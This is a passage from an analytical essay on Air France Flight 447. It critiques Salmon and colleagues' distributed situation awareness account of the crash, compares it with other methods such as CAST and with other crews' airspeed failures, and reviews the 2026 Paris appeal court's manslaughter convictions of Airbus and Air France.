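Griffin, Young and Stanton (2010), in *Investigating accident causation through information network modelling*, had already applied a related method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), to the 1989 crash of a Boeing 737-400 at Kegworth in England, in which the pilots shut down the wrong engine. They looked for the agents and pieces of information that had mattered most, and traced part of the cause to a broken link between the engine vibration indicator and the pilots. According to Salmon and colleagues, the study also concluded that analysts of adverse events should not distinguish between human and non-human agents, and that failed transactions lie at the root of all adverse events in aviation, a claim that one crash cannot support. Griffin (2010) tried to validate predictions from the information-network approach in a flight simulator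 for a doctoral thesis, but this was six years before the four kinds of failed transaction were proposed.

Salmon and colleagues call for further research to test and validate the four kinds. The obvious candidate is Stanton and Harvey's *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, published the following year. They wanted to predict failures instead of explaining past ones, and they studied the Royal Navy's use of low-flying Hawk jets to imitate missiles attacking a frigate. With the help of an expert on these flights, they drew a network of seven agents with 19 links, one of ten tasks with 12 links, and one of 25 pieces of information. They then "broke" each link between agents or tasks and asked what would happen if each piece of information that should have passed along it did not. For instance, if pilots do not report near misses, the officer responsible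 for the risk never learns of them.

This "broken-links" method identified 137 potential risks. It also showed how risk can move from one part of the system to another. The Navy had raised the jets' minimum height to protect their pilots, but jets flying higher simulate missiles less realistically, so the frigate's crew trained less well for a real attack. Unlike the Flight 447 networks, Stanton and Harvey's diagram also marks which agent holds each piece of information.

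Stanton and Harvey's method, however, is only a limited test of the four kinds of transaction. A broken link means that information fails to pass, which is roughly an absent transaction. The method does not model false airspeeds or a warning that the receiver misreads. Stanton and Harvey also present it as an alternative to classifying errors into types, and the four kinds are a small classification, though of exchanges rather than people's mistakes.

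Six years later, in *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, Stanton (2023) still listed "wrong" information among possible future developments, along with models that change over time and combinations of several failures. For past accidents, he used a related method to find broken nodes instead of broken links. When a test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, for example, 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 agents and 8 of 26 pieces of information counted as broken. These figures do not test the four kinds either, because they count nodes and not the ways in which exchanges between them failed.

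A real test would also have to include flights that ended safely. The 13 earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings also lacked some of the same information, and networks for those flights could show which gaps were unique to Flight 447. *The Accident Network (AcciNet)*, by Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, moves toward this with a newer method of accident analysis that describes how normal performance and failure interact.

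## The argument against blaming the pilots

Salmon and colleagues used their networks to support the advice from their reply to Dekker, that investigators should ask why the system lost awareness, not who did. The argument has three premises:

1. People and equipment each held some of the awareness that Flight 447 needed, and none of them held all of it.
2. Exchanges failed between people, between people and equipment, and between pieces of equipment. The earliest failure, between the Pitot tubes and the cockpit systems, involved no human at all.
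3. Investigators who concentrate on one person's understanding end up with remedies for that person, such as retraining and reprisals, and these do not make the system safer.

The claims about which information failed to arrive are fairly well supported, since most of them come from the BEA. The argument also depends heavily on its claim about remedies, which has the least support. Salmon and colleagues cite earlier writing by Dekker and by the psychologist James Reason for it, but offer no evidence from this crash. The pilots had died, so nobody could punish them, and the BEA wanted better stall training for airline pilots in general. The objection works well against punishment but much less well against training, because teaching every pilot something new also changes the system, much as a new display does.

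### Making the sidestick visible

Salmon and colleagues want remedies that improve the exchange of information. They say designers should work out what information a crew needs, who or what should pass it on, and how to convey it when the workload is high. Their one worked example is the pilot flying's nose-up inputs, which his colleague did not know about. They say pilots should talk about their inputs as part of threat and error management, the routine by which a crew watches for hazards and slips. The cockpit should also reveal the inputs, for instance through feedback in the sidestick, so that the information still gets through if one channel fails.

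The cockpit conversation suggests that the second channel matters more. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, reproduce the exchange in which the pilot not flying warned his colleague about the speed. The pilot flying answered, "Okay, okay, okay I'm going back down." He did lower the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. His answer therefore gave a misleading picture, which a stick that moved with his would have corrected. The A330's synthetic voice calls "dual input" only when both pilots move their sticks at once, so it doesn't alert one pilot when only the other is pulling.

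The remedy is sensible, though it would have done less about the stall itself. A pilot who believes the aircraft is flying too fast may see nothing wrong with a stick held back. Crews will not describe their inputs under stress unless someone trains them to, so half of the remedy depends on training, the kind of measure Salmon and colleagues distrust.

### Unhelpful to name, but still a cause

Salmon and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that an individual's loss of situation awareness "cannot possibly be labelled as the cause of an accident". They accept that individuals do lose situation awareness, but say that concentrating on these losses is neither appropriate nor useful. They then contradict this by saying that systems lose situation awareness and the individuals in them do not.

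Even without the contradiction, the conclusion would not follow. Gravity contributes to every air crash, but investigators don't list it because nobody can do anything about it. Similarly, a pilot's misunderstanding could help cause a crash even if naming it never helped anyone prevent another.

The best reply is that investigators have to choose among a huge number of causes, and prevention is a good basis for choosing. This justifies paying more attention to the causes that somebody can change. It also supports Salmon and colleagues' more careful summary of their findings, which calls it inappropriate to point to a loss of awareness by the aircrew "only". It does not justify removing the crew from the list of causes, and investigators who did that would have had less reason to recommend training in high-altitude stalls.

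### What other crews did with the same failure

The sustained pull on the stick is harder for the theory to explain. The pilot flying knew he was holding the stick back, as he later told the captain, so he did not lack this information. DSA is a theory about knowledge, and its networks have no separate place for actions, so the pull appears mainly as something the pilot not flying did not know.

The BEA studied 13 earlier losses of airspeed. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and in 12 the flight controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The stall warning sounded in nine. In one case, a speed reading remained invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, compared with 29 seconds on the left display of Flight 447.

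The pilots at the controls gave priority to the flight path, and either held the cruise attitude or descended. Five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Four of the 13 crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. Two of these thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed, and the other two thought the speeds were wrong rather than unreliable. A crew could therefore fly safely without a correct diagnosis, as long as nobody made large, sustained control inputs.

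An incident on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to the events on Flight 447. The BEA left it out of the 13 because it had no crew report, but described it separately. On 12 November 2003, ice blocked at least two of the aircraft's Pitot tubes at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disengaged, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. Their inputs set off the stall warning several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. For four minutes, the forces on the aircraft varied between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

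The first pull on the sidestick on Flight 447 was therefore not unique, but the crew responded differently to the stall warning. That difference is hard to explain if the decisive failures were in passing on information, because the warning reached both crews.

Salmon and colleagues could answer that the cues on Flight 447 were worse, because the first warnings were shortened and the flight director gave misleading commands. They could also point out that a run of safe flights proves little. If one crew in 15 lost control after such a failure, 13 safe flights in a row would still happen about 40 per cent of the time. A risk of that size would be intolerable in an airliner, and replacing one pilot would not remove it.

 

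Both answers are good reasons to change the aircraft and the training, but the pilot's pull on the sidestick was still a cause of the crash. Some of the BEA's hypotheses about why he kept pulling, such as his earlier wish to climb, don't involve a failed exchange of information in the cockpit.

### Whether the official report blamed the crew

Salmon and colleagues present their analysis as a correction to an official report that emphasised the crew's failure to understand. But the BEA had already named training, the displays and the handling of earlier incidents among its explanations. In *Pilot Error*, the journalist Christine Negroni quoted the BEA's head as saying that "this crew and most crews were not prepared to face such an event". Others also looked beyond the pilots without using DSA. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* said the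 report pointed to systemic failings in the state's supervision of the airline, and a case study by NASA (2012) listed aircraft design and pilot training as underlying issues.

In defence of Salmon and colleagues, the BEA put its sequence of six events first, and five of them concern the crew. That order seems to have shaped how people remember the report. A Reuters article, published in Insurance Journal as *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), still described it as focusing mainly on the actions of pilots. The BEA can fairly be criticised for how it presented the causes, but the criticism of its findings is weaker.

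### Accounts that reach beyond the cockpit

The networks cover little more than one aircraft. This is a limit of how the theory was applied more than of the theory itself, since the same authors included budgets and unreported near misses when they discussed the level crossing at Kerang.

Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method based on the work of Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from a wider system. Leveson wanted accident models to go beyond blame and cover social and organisational structures. CAST treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators constrain manufacturers and airlines through certification and rules, airlines constrain crews through procedures and training, and each level depends on feedback from the one below. The analyst draws this hierarchy and identifies where and why control or feedback was inadequate. Thomas and Malmquist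 (2018) drew one for a case involving a Boeing aircraft, with the crew at the bottom and the aviation authorities near the top. A 2019 CAST analysis of Flight 447 also extends to the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators.

CAST and the distributed situation awareness analysis treat earlier incidents differently. According to Negroni, Air France pilots reported nine episodes of false speed readings in the 13 months before the crash. In CAST's control hierarchy, these reports are feedback, so an analyst would ask why they did so little to change training. The table of failed transactions in the distributed situation awareness analysis does not include them. CAST also allows for mistakes by operators. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching slides on the method, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, note that an accident almost always involves operator "error" along with flawed management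 decisions and design flaws. CAST does not require the analyst to decide whether a display is aware of anything.

Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik asked instead why a competent crew coped so badly with a brief fault. They arranged the voice recording, the flight data, the BEA's commentary and a book by an A330 pilot in a 118-row timeline. Each then separately searched it for points where people or equipment had exceeded their limits.

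Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue that automation protects pilots from dangerous situations and so stops them from learning what those situations are like. Pilots on long flights spend little time flying by hand, and the computers normally prevent them from getting near a stall. On Flight 447 the autopilot and the stall protection cut out at the same time, just when the crew faced something outside their experience. Safety researchers call the general pattern the "paradox of almost totally safe systems", in which measures that prevent routine errors can leave people less able to handle rare failures.

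This explains the rough handling by the pilot flying better than the networks do. The aircraft rolled left and right ten times in 30 seconds, as one might expect with a pilot who had never practised flying by hand at that height. The explanation fits the long pull less well, because the crews of the 13 earlier flights had worked with similar automation. Oliver and colleagues relied largely on the BEA's material, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

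### The French judgments

Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in August 2019, but a chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal sent it to trial in May 2021. The lower court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. Prosecutors had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash, and Reuters attributes the acquittal to their failure to prove the second point.

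The prosecution appealed ten days later. According to key points published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court's summary, *Les fautes retenues* ("the faults found"), lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France. The last column of the table gives the closest entry to each fault among the failed transactions that Salmon and colleagues listed.

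| Company | Fault found by the court | Closest failed transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The ECAM showed no general message explaining the origin of the failure | The ECAM did not give the reason for the autopilot's disconnection |
| Airbus | It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident | The pilots misunderstood the stall warning |
| Airbus | It underrated the failure as "major" instead of "dangerous" | None |
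| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines about the icing risk | The co-pilots did not discuss the risk of losing speed information |
| Air France | Its training did not prepare crews for the situation | None |
| Air France | It made too little use of its crews' incident reports from 2008 and 2009 | None |

The ECAM is the only close match between the court's findings and the failed transactions. Most of the court's other findings concern decisions the companies made on the ground. The court's list does not include many of the failed transactions involving people in the cockpit, such as the captain's missing instructions.

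The court held that a message on the ECAM would have allowed the crew to react properly. This is plausible but not certain. The pilot not flying said that they had lost the speeds within about 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, so he already knew part of what the message would have conveyed. The BEA also found that some crews in similar incidents saw no use in the "unreliable airspeed" procedure because they were sure the speeds were wrong. A message might still have helped by showing that the other faults on the screen had a single origin.

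The court reasoned that a higher severity rating for the icing failure would have allowed the European regulator to order changes and ground the aircraft. But according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the regulator had examined the icing incidents before the crash and confirmed the severity of the failure. Some of the responsibility for the rating therefore seems to lie with the regulator, which was not on trial.

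On the stall procedure, the court cited experts who believed the aircraft could still be recovered at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain returned. Oliver and colleagues thought recovery was probably possible until the last minute or so. Both estimates conflict with the view that the captain returned too late to save the aircraft. If the estimates are right, the stall warning's misleading silences after his return matter more to the outcome.

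The defence had argued that the pilots' faults alone caused the accident and so broke the causal chain from the companies' conduct. The court rejected this argument outright, saying that the case file did not support it. It found that each company's negligence had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the situation in which the deaths occurred. The aviation blog Fear of Landing, in *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026), reports that the ruling also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the deaths. That may describe their legal liability, but as an account of causes it would be as one-sided as blaming only the pilots.

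SNPL, France's main airline pilots' union and a civil party to the case, welcomed the judgment and said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error. Salmon and colleagues would agree, but they advise asking why a crash happened instead of who was to blame. The judgment does not follow that advice, since a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant was negligent, and this one named two. Salmon and colleagues name no culprit, and their reasoning would count against blaming the engineers who designed the ECAM messages as much as the pilots who read them.

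Airbus announced on the day of the judgment that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at those earlier stages. Airbus does not mention there that prosecutors asked for the maximum fine at the appeal trial. Air France, which has repeatedly denied the charges, also said it would appeal. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that a second full retrial was possible if the Court of Cassation found fault with the verdict.
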